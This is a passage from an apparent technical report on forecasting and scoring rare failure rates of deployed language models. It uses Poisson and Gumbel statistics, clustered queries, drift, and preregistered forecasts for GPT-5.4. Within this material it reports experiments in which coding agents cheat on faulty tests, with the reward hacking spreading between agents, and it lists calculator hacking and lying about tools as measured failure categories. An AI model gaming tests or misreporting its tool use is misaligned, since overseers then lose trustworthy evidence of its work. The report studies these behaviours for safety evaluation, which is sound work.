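Even with the block, much of the improvement may come from squeezing the scores together. If the highest scores move closer together, the errors shrink even when the shape of the tail is no easier to forecast. In later runs on a harder version of the password task, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated the gain without this effect. The main method had reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after the adjustment, the forecast was about five times worse than before training. They regard the squeezing as a valid improvement, and it did make the model much safer, but it doesn't by itself make rare failures follow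 a predictable pattern.

They therefore developed a version that limits both the squeezing and the other changes to the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on the password task and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of this gain remained after the adjustment. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 means cutting the typical error, measured in powers of ten, by a little under half.

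A large reduction in squared error also doesn't guarantee an informative forecast. On the harder password task, at least one prompt almost always extracted the password from a four-billion-parameter model. Predicting the same very high risk every time gave a squared error of 0.009 for the untrained model, lower than the trained model's 0.113 with real forecasts. But the constant prediction couldn't have distinguished a safe model from a dangerous one.

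Training a model against a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk. The score in these experiments covers only the first fragment of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later on. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from trained four-billion-parameter models and found no leaks anywhere in them, compared with 388 from the untrained model. Models trained directly to leak less also had none.

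In an earlier attempt on WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved for all twelve trained models, but Schwarzer and Niekum later found that the models' replies had collapsed, often into strings of asterisks. They don't count those results as evidence for the method. The safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour had been checking the wrong part of the output. The gentler version used a corrected safeguard, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

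The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems have. Training also requires the developer to score deployment-sized sets of queries. The new passwords and prompts in the final tests were the same kinds as in training. The method can therefore reduce the error from a rare kind of query that the developer knows about and has examples of, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with kinds nobody has thought of.

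## Calculating the randomness that remains in deployment

Even if a developer knew the exact elicitation probability of every possible query and how often users send each one, the queries that arrive and the outputs the model samples would still depend on chance. But the developer could calculate how much uncertainty that leaves.

### The number of failures

If *n* queries arrive independently and the model answers each once, every output has the same chance of being a failure, namely the average elicitation probability. The number of failures therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. When failures are rare, this is almost identical to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on λ, the expected number of failures:

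chance of exactly *k* failures = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The standard deviation is √λ. It grows more slowly than λ, so large counts are more predictable in relative terms.

| Expected failures (λ) | Chance of none | Central 95% range | Standard deviation relative to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0 to 1 | 316% |
| 1 | 37% | 0 to 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 to 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4 to 17 | 32% |
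| 100 | almost zero | 81 to 120 | 10% |

A developer who correctly expects ten failures could easily see five or fifteen. Neither result would be evidence that the forecast was wrong.

The same calculation can show when a forecast missed by more than chance would explain. In the GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues checked after release, the judge flagged about 26 replies for help with self-harm, and chance alone would typically move that count by about five. For calculator hacking, the forecast rate implied about 12 flagged replies, but the measured rate implied about 246. A Poisson count with a mean of 12 exceeds 24 less than 0.1% of the time, so chance in deployment can't explain a count of 246.

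If queries arrive independently, a deployment with a few very dangerous queries is as predictable as one with the same average risk spread evenly over every query. Model A from earlier has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, while model B always fails on one query in a million. In ten million queries, both should produce ten failures, with a 95% range of 4 to 17. The randomness comes from sampling outputs for model A and from which queries arrive for model B.

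Wang describes splitting the total variance into query noise and output noise. Sets of elicitation probabilities with the same average have the same total variance and differ only in how it is divided between the two.

The division would matter to a developer who had the exact list of queries in advance, because the list would determine model B's number of failures but would not help predict model A's.

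### The worst query

The same reasoning gives the distribution of worst-query risk. If a share *S* of all queries score above some level ψ, the deployment will contain *nS* such queries on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−*nS*). This is also the chance that the highest score in the deployment is at most ψ.

In the Gumbel-tail method, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, and the forecast *Q*(*n*) is the score at which *nS* = 1. Substituting the line into e^(−*nS*) gives:

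chance that the highest score is at most ψ = exp(−exp(−(ψ − *Q*(*n*))/*s*)), where *s* = −1/*a*

This is a Gumbel distribution. The number of queries appears only in *Q*(*n*), which shifts the distribution upwards. The standard deviation is about 1.28*s* for a deployment of any size. An average becomes more predictable with more queries because each one contributes a little, but the maximum always depends on a single query.

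In the worked extrapolation, *s* is about 0.22. The table shows where the highest elicitation probability would fall in 90% of deployments, assuming the fitted line is exactly right.

| Deployment queries | Perfect forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.015% to 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | 4.2% to 28% |
| 1 million | 22% | 15% to 46% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 66% to 85% |

Each range covers 0.90 units of score. The percentages get closer together only because probabilities have less room to rise as they approach 100%.

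The upper limit of each range is simply the forecast for a deployment 19.5 times as large, and the lower limit is the forecast for one about a third as large. A developer who expects 100,000 queries and wants only a 5% chance of forecasting too low would therefore use the forecast for 1.95 million.

The formula gives a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that the highest score stays at or below *Q*(*n*), so even a perfect forecast of *Q*(*n*) is too low in 63% of deployments. To make the forecast equally likely to be too high or too low, a developer can replace *n* with 1.44*n*, which raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8.3% to 10%. Of the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues, 34% were too low. That share should be compared with 63% instead of 50%, so their method's tendency to overestimate was stronger than it looks.

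These ranges also depend on the shape of the tail. As the deployment grows, the highest score becomes more predictable if scores have an upper limit and less predictable if the tail is heavy. With a straight tail, the randomness that remains in deployment makes up about a third of the minimum squared error that Schwarzer and Niekum calculated for forecasts from ten scores.

### Queries that arrive in groups

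Real queries don't arrive independently. People copy prompts from each other and try again after a refusal. A business may put the same system prompt in front of every conversation or give hundreds of agents the same task.

If the ten million queries consist of a million different prompts, each sent ten times, the expected number of failures is still ten, but the variance becomes λ × (1 + (*c* − 1)ρ). Here *c* is the number of copies of each prompt, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between queries. Kaur used the same factor, 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, for near-duplicate test prompts. The value of ρ is essentially 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The table adds a model C, which fails 10% of the time on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest, so its ρ is 0.1.

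| Model | Standard deviation, no copies | Standard deviation, ten copies | Chance of no failures, no copies | Chance of no failures, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| C | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| B | 3.2 | 10 | 0.005% | 37% |

Copies make no difference to model A, because each copy independently has the same tiny risk of failure. Model B's failures come ten at a time. The deployment should contain one failure-causing prompt on average, so it has a 37% chance of containing none, and the 95% range for the number of failures is 0 to 30.

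Groups of very different sizes are harder to summarise. Suppose that prompts used once cause nine failures on average, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone posts an attack that causes 1,000 more. The expected total is ten and the standard deviation is about 32. But in the 99.9% of deployments without such an attack, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of nine. The developer would do better to report the chance and size of the large group separately than to include it in one average.

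Retries can raise the average as well as the spread. Someone who keeps resending a risky query adds more risky queries to the deployment, so a forecast based on single attempts will be too low.

### Failures with a shared cause

A bug in August 2025 shows how failures can cluster in deployed models, although it did not involve dangerous outputs. It sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server, which made the responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a routine change in how the company spread work across servers then raised this share to 16% in the worst hour. The bad responses were also concentrated among certain users, because a server that had wrongly received one request was likely to receive the same user's follow-ups. A calculation that treated each request as independent would have greatly underestimated how much the number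 of bad responses could vary.

The other incident was ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces it partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

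This difference between personalities would add no spread if each response had a fixed, independent 2.5% chance of using the Nerdy one. But one event can change that share for everybody, and averaging over billions of responses doesn't remove the effect. If the share doubled, total mentions would rise by about two thirds. They would fall by about as much if OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality and its users wrote the same prompts under another one. OpenAI did turn it off in March 2026.

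Agents that share a model also tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions where at least one did. For comparison, if each had failed independently on 10% of missions, that figure would have been about 5%.

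Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent has to work with whatever the first gives it. But replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association, which suggests that shared weaknesses also contribute. Choosing a model from another company gave no clear further benefit.

Other work also finds that programs or models from different sources don't necessarily fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs that coding agents had written in three languages and found 81 cross-language pairs with exactly the same failures. Such matches were common even between different agents, although many other pairs failed in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more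 often than expected by chance.

One agent's failure can also cause another's. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. They could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

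Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

A shared instruction could have a similar effect without any contact between agents. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents given only an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. A developer who put that instruction in a system prompt would raise the risk in every conversation at once.

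These experiments are evidence that failures can spread between agents, but they don't measure how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But if a model does copy its teammates, testing agents singly would give the wrong average failure rate and the wrong variation around it.

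### Always choosing the most likely text

A developer can use deterministic decoding, which makes a model output the most likely next fragment of text every time instead of sampling. In principle, each query then either always causes a failure or never does, so every elicitation probability is 0 or 1.

Deterministic decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the randomness in which queries arrive. In effect, it turns a model like A into one like B. If the queries are independent, the number of failures still follows a binomial distribution, with the same spread as for any other model with the same failure rate. When users copy prompts, deterministic decoding can make the number of failures less predictable, because the copies of a prompt either all fail or all succeed.

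Deterministic decoding will usually change the failure rate. For two-option questions, Jones and colleagues counted a system prompt as causing a misaligned action if the misaligned answer had a probability above 50%, which is when deterministic decoding would select it. If the five invented queries were questions of this kind, the failure rate would fall from 10% to zero, because the highest failure probability among them is 40%. A query with a 51% failure probability would go from failing about half the time to failing every time. With longer answers, the developer has to run the query to find out whether it fails, since the most likely text can be harmless even when harmful answers are more likely in total.

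Deterministic decoding also stops an attacker from succeeding by resending exactly the same words, but the attacker can still reword the request.

Some randomness may remain even with deterministic decoding. Anthropic found in December 2024 that, in this setting, its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most likely token because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. A deeper bug in the same code, which surfaced in August 2025, depended on unrelated factors such as which operations had run earlier, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

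### Whether chance or the forecast matters more

A real developer doesn't know the failure rate exactly. Let *r* be the relative error of the forecast rate, meaning its standard deviation divided by its expected value. For any given rate, chance contributes a variance of about λ to the number of failures. Uncertainty about the rate contributes (*r*λ)². Adding these and dividing by λ² gives:

relative variance of the count ≈ 1/λ + *r*²

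The two terms are equal when λ = 1/*r*². With a relative error of 50%, that happens at four expected failures.

| Expected failures | From chance (1/λ) | From the forecast (*r*²) | Typical relative error of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 112% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 50% |

Below four expected failures, chance causes most of the error, and a better evaluation set would hardly help. A perfect forecast of the rate would reduce the typical error only from 112% to 100% with one expected failure, but from 51% to 10% with 100 expected failures.

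OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5× for its simulated deployments, which gives a similar crossover. If the errors are log-normal, that median corresponds to a relative error of about 66%, and the two terms are equal at a little over two expected failures.

When a type of failure shows up in the test, the choice of evaluation set almost always adds more error to the forecast than chance in deployment does. If a developer estimates the failure rate by counting *k* failures, the relative error is about 1/√*k*. Four failures in the test give a relative error of 50%, but a deployment 1,000 times as large should then produce about 4,000 failures, so chance in deployment adds little error. Chance is the larger source of error only for failures so rare that the whole deployment should contain a handful at most. A test with no failures usually can't bound such rates tightly enough, so the developer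 has to estimate them by extrapolation or from some other source.

Extrapolated rates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a standard deviation describes such large errors poorly. The developer can instead calculate the probability of an outcome at each plausible rate and average the results. Suppose 0.1, 1 and 10 expected failures are equally likely. The chance of no failures is then 90%, 37% or almost zero, which averages to 42%. Averaging the rates first would give 3.7 expected failures and only a 2.5% chance of none, which is wrong because it treats an uncertain rate as a known one.

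Clusters increase the first term. If model B receives every prompt ten times, 1/λ becomes 10/λ. With a relative error of 50%, chance is then the larger source of uncertainty up to 40 expected failures instead of four.

### Drift during a deployment

A failure rate can also change after release because users' habits change or the developer adjusts the product. Unlike chance, this drift changes the expected number of failures. It adds a term to the formula that, like *r*², doesn't shrink as the deployment grows.

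Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more within a deployment than between successive models. This was true at the median, but above the 75th percentile the variation between models was greater, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. They excluded weeks with unusually few conversations and left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

They warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during a deployment confound this comparison. Some of the variation may therefore come from OpenAI's own changes rather than from what users asked. A developer can't control what users ask, but it can repeat the forecast before changing a system prompt.

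Some of the variation is probably also chance. The study had about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,600 a week. At GPT-5's overall rate of 7.7 per 100,000 for graphic violence, a typical week would contain about one flagged reply. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, about a third of the weeks would have contained none.

A developer can look for drift by comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean, which should be about equal if the counts vary only by chance. This works much better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose the true rate varies by 50% from week to week. A category with one expected failure a week would have a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, a difference that is impossible to detect in 14 weeks. Fabricated facts, which GPT-5.2 produced roughly 70 times a week in the sampled conversations, would have a variance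 about 18 times the mean.

Clusters also push the variance above the mean. A copied prompt will often cause a short burst of similar failures, whereas drift tends to last for several weeks and affect many kinds of conversation, so looking at the failures helps distinguish the two.

The effects of several small changes at once can be hard to tell from chance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product in March and April 2026, none of which altered the underlying models. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, and added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic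 at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The system-prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests during the investigation linked it to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it four days after its release.

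## Stating the forecast and scoring it after release

A developer can combine the uncertainty from the evaluation set with the randomness of deployment by simulating both many times:

1. Draw a new evaluation set at random from the tested queries, allowing repeats. If some queries are near-duplicates, draw whole families of them.
2. Make the forecast again from this set, including any weights or fitted line.
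3. Draw *n* deployment queries from the new forecast, each with its elicitation probability.
4. Draw one output for each query and count the failures. Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency don't need this step.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This range is a prediction interval. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether any failure occurs, the forecast is a single probability, the share of repeats with at least one failure.

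Williams and colleagues, for example, forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 25.1 replies flagged for hateful content per 100,000, which implies about 50 in a simulation of 200,000 conversations. They checked the forecast against about 700,000 real conversations. If the true rate were exactly 25.1, chance in deployment would give a 95% range of about 21 to 29 per 100,000. Resampling the evaluation set as well widens this to about 18 to 33. The measured rate was 39.0 per 100,000, above both ranges.

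The same calculation gives a 95% range for each of the 20 categories, and only 11 of these ranges contain the measured rate. The calculation accounts for chance in the choice of queries and outputs, but not for an unrealistic test environment or a change in what users ask.

Past forecasts give a more realistic range because all of these causes contribute to their errors. Williams and colleagues published 18 retrospective forecasts of harmful content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the largest error was a factor of about four. If a new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with those 18, it has a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, of being the largest. Under that assumption, dividing and multiplying 25.1 by four gives a range of about 6 to 100 with about 95% confidence. The confidence is probably somewhat lower, since the 18 errors come from only two releases and may share causes.

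Step 1 needs to change in two cases. If the test had no failures, every resample will also have none, and the range will run from zero to zero. The developer can instead draw the failure rate from a prior updated with the test result. Resampling also works poorly for worst-query risk, because the forecast uses so few queries. In that case, the developer can draw artificial scores from the fitted line.

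The second change greatly widens the forecast range in the worked extrapolation from 1,000 queries to 100,000. If the line were known exactly, the highest elicitation probability would fall between 4.2% and 28% in 90% of deployments. If the developer has to estimate the slope from how far the top nine scores lie above the tenth, the 90% range is roughly 0.6% to 55%, even if the tail is perfectly straight.

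### A completed forecast statement

Nobody can check a forecast without knowing exactly what it covers. A full statement for the hateful-content forecast might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies that the judge flags as hateful |
| Population | ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data, without temporary chats, business accounts, staff use, other companies' software or attached files |
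| Period | Days 7 to 21 after release |
| Judge | GPT-5 Thinking, with instructions frozen before release |
| Forecast | 25 per 100,000 replies |
| Range | 6 to 100 per 100,000, if the error is like those for the two previous releases |
| Not covered by the range | New kinds of use, large changes to the product, mistakes by the judge, and the excluded conversations |

The judge and the test environment need to stay the same, or at least remain available for a rerun. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 56 in 100,000 of that model's replies would violate the harassment policy, before any extra safeguards. Less than three months later, OpenAI forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models the same way, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the apparent sixfold improvement probably came from changes in the measurement.

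### When underestimates cost more

Someone deciding whether to release a model should consider the chance of exceeding an acceptable limit, not only the central forecast. Suppose the limit for hateful content is 50 per 100,000, and releasing a model that exceeds it would be nine times as bad as delaying one that doesn't. Delay is then the better choice on average whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 10%.

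The forecast of 25 is half the limit of 50, but in 5 of the 18 earlier forecasts (28%), the measured rate was more than twice the forecast. An error that large would put this rate over the limit, so the developer should delay the release or add safeguards. The measured rate turned out to be 39, so a delay would have been unnecessary. But when a bad release is so much worse than an unnecessary delay, the developer should accept many such delays to avoid one bad release.

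The developer should still publish 25 as the forecast, without adding a safety margin. Other readers may weigh overestimates and underestimates differently, and they can't remove a margin if they don't know its size.

### Scoring a failure rate

The simplest score is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast/measured and measured/forecast. For hateful content it is 39.0/25.1, or 1.55×.

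If either count is zero, this ratio is infinite or undefined. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces a rate of *K* failures in *N* replies with

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1)

The estimated failure rate is the mean of the posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior. No failures in 200,000 replies gives an estimate of 0.25 per 100,000, and no failures in two million gives 0.025 per 100,000. When a count is zero, the error therefore depends partly on the sample size.

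Some of the error is noise. OpenAI estimates how much from the number of flagged replies in the simulation, *k*₁, and the number in real use, *k*₂. If the true rates are equal, the logarithm of the ratio between the measured rates has a standard deviation of about √(1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂). For GPT-5.4's self-harm forecast, with roughly 11 and 26 flagged replies, noise alone would produce an error below about 1.8× in 90% of cases, so the actual error of 1.5× is no evidence of a flaw in the simulation. For hateful content, the equivalent limit is about 1.3×, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the actual error of 1.55×.

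For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed count was under the forecast *p*:

penalty per reply = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

When failures are rare, the penalty is very close to *p* − *q* log *p*, where *q* is the measured rate. The simulation's forecast of 0.000251 gives 0.000251 + 0.00039 × 8.29, or 0.003484. Even a perfect forecast would have a penalty of 0.003451, so only the excess over that matters. The table compares the simulation with the study's two baselines: the estimate calibrated from Challenging Prompts and the assumption that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

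| Forecast for hateful content | Per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | Extra penalty per 100,000 replies, compared with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 25.1 | 1.55× | 3.3 |
| Challenging Prompts, calibrated | 18.6 | 2.1× | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2's rate, unchanged | 17.9 | 2.2× | 9.3 |

The two scores agree here but differ in two ways. The log-likelihood's extra penalty is proportional to the measured rate, so a twofold error counts 100 times as much for a failure that is 100 times as common. The log-likelihood also penalises overestimates more than underestimates, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want. A forecast ten times too high gets nearly five times the extra penalty of one ten times too low.

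### A score for very rare failures

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a scoring rule that can reverse this imbalance. If *q* is the true probability and *p* the estimate, the penalty is

∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*

They multiply this by *q*^(α − 2), so that an error of a given ratio counts about equally however rare the failure is. A higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is exactly zero, as it often is with some methods for rare failures.

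The table gives penalties when ε is a thousandth of the true probability. The suggested uses for 1.5 and above are Parulekar and Liu's.

| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5.9 | Nearly the same as binomial log-likelihood |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 | Oversight of ordinary products |
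| 3 | 0.4 | 40 | 499,500 | Audits of catastrophic risk |

An optional setting, γ, gives more weight to the rarest events, so that an event ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much.

With the integral alone, forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating, because for any α the best forecast is the average of the plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. Binomial log-likelihood has the same property, but multiplicative error doesn't. In the earlier example, where 0.1, 1 and 10 expected failures were equally likely, the best forecast is 3.7 under the integral or log-likelihood and 1 under multiplicative error. Multiplying the integral by *q*^(α − 2) also changes the best forecast unless α is 2, because some plausible rates then count more than others. In the example, it becomes 0.27 when α is 1 and 9.1 when α is 3. A developer should therefore choose the scoring rule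 before making the forecast.

The new rule also needs the true probability, which nobody knows for a rare failure in deployment. Even for the tiny models that Parulekar and Liu tested, the measured probability of a one-in-a-billion event had a typical error of 48%. For now, the rule is mainly useful for choosing between estimation methods on problems where researchers can measure the true probability.

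### The preregistered GPT-5.4 test

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the measured rates. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

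After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. There was a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. They had also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The table shows how often the simulation scored better than each baseline. The *p*-value comes from a test that swaps the two methods' scores in every possible combination of categories. It is the share of these combinations in which the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed.

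| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The study therefore does not support the claim that the simulation is more accurate than assuming no change. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

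The typing error explains almost all of how the first comparison changed between April and the final version. With the wrong rate of 74, the simulation's estimate of 127.2 looked much better than assuming no change, because it was closer to the measured rate of 322.3. With the correct rate, the estimate was much worse than assuming no change. This error in one category changed which method had the better average score.

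The third preregistered prediction was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the chance of missing any new behaviour that common is below 5%.

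The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the prediction. But the assumption about what the audit would detect has little support beyond the calculator-hacking case, which was much more common. If the audit needed 100 examples to detect a behaviour, the threshold would rise to about 0.018%. Even at the lower threshold, a new failure could occur almost 30 times in every million replies without contradicting the audit's result.

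### Predicting direction but not the rate

The simulation was good at predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall, especially when they changed a lot. But it can still score worse than a forecast of no change. Suppose the simulation always gives half the true rate. If the true rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000, the simulated rate rises from 10 to 15. The direction is correct, but 15 is off by a factor of two, while the old rate of 20 is off by a factor of only 1.5. When the true rate rises, the simulation gives the better forecast only if the rate more than doubles.

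The harassment results fit this pattern. The measured rate rose only 1.1×, from 56.0 to 63.4, while the simulated rate of 36.5 was too low by a factor of 1.7. Across the 20 categories, the simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation.

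Multiplying the old measured rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one would remove the bias if it were the same for both models. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which reduces the error from 1.7× to about 1.2×. But across the nine categories with published figures for both simulations, the adjustment improves the forecast for four, worsens it for three and barely changes it for two. The bias seems to vary too much between models for this adjustment to be reliable.

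### Forecasts of rare events

If a developer forecasts a 30% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, one deployment can't show that the forecast was wrong. A deployment without a failure is the more likely outcome under that forecast, but events with a 30% chance also happen often.

The outcome can still provide some evidence about which of two forecasts is better. If the developer forecast a 30% chance of failure and a rival forecast 3%, a failure would be ten times as probable under the developer's forecast. A deployment without a failure would favour the rival's forecast, but only by a factor of 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4. A single failure can therefore be strong evidence against a forecast that failure is almost impossible, but a single deployment without one barely helps distinguish a moderate risk from a small one.

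The developer may not learn whether a forecast of a very rare failure was right. A post-release check of 700,000 conversations would probably miss a failure that happened once in ten million. To score such a forecast, the developer would have to monitor nearly all the traffic with a judge that makes very few false alarms, or rely on someone reporting the failure.

A more practical check uses the elicitation probabilities of real queries after release. Schwarzer and Niekum use the lower-ranked scores to check forecasts for smaller deployments. With 100,000 scored queries, for example, the tenth-highest score tests the forecast for 10,000 queries. If the forecast is already wrong for 10,000 queries, it is hard to trust for a billion, but a good result at 10,000 doesn't show that the tail stays straight.

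### Pooling many forecasts

Many forecasts together can show whether a method's probabilities are about right. If a developer makes 20 independent forecasts of 30% and the true chance is 30% each time, there is about a 97.5% probability that between 2 and 10 of the events will happen. This is still a weak test, because the count would also fall in that range about a quarter of the time if the true chance were 60%, and about four fifths of the time if it were 15%. The developer would need roughly 60 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true figure was 15%.

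A developer can reach such numbers only by pooling forecasts across behaviours, models and periods, and the pooled forecasts aren't independent. Williams and colleagues have 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates, but these come from three releases of related models. A flaw in the test environment can affect many categories at once. Pooling several weeks of one deployment reduces the noise in the measured rate and shows how much the rate drifts, but it mostly tests the same forecast again. New releases provide better evidence, especially if they change how people use the product.

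Pooling can also hide the worst errors. The median error was 1.5×, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make the method less trustworthy for release decisions, because a large predicted increase might come from the simulation rather than the model.

The pooled log-likelihood has the opposite problem, because a few common failures dominate it. In the comparison with unchanged rates, fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about 81% of the total difference between the methods, counting gains and losses alike. Extremism accounts for about 0.4%, although its forecast was 3.5 times too low. A method could badly underestimate the rarest and most serious categories and still score well overall. The developer should therefore also publish the error for each category and set a separate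 limit for the ones that matter most.
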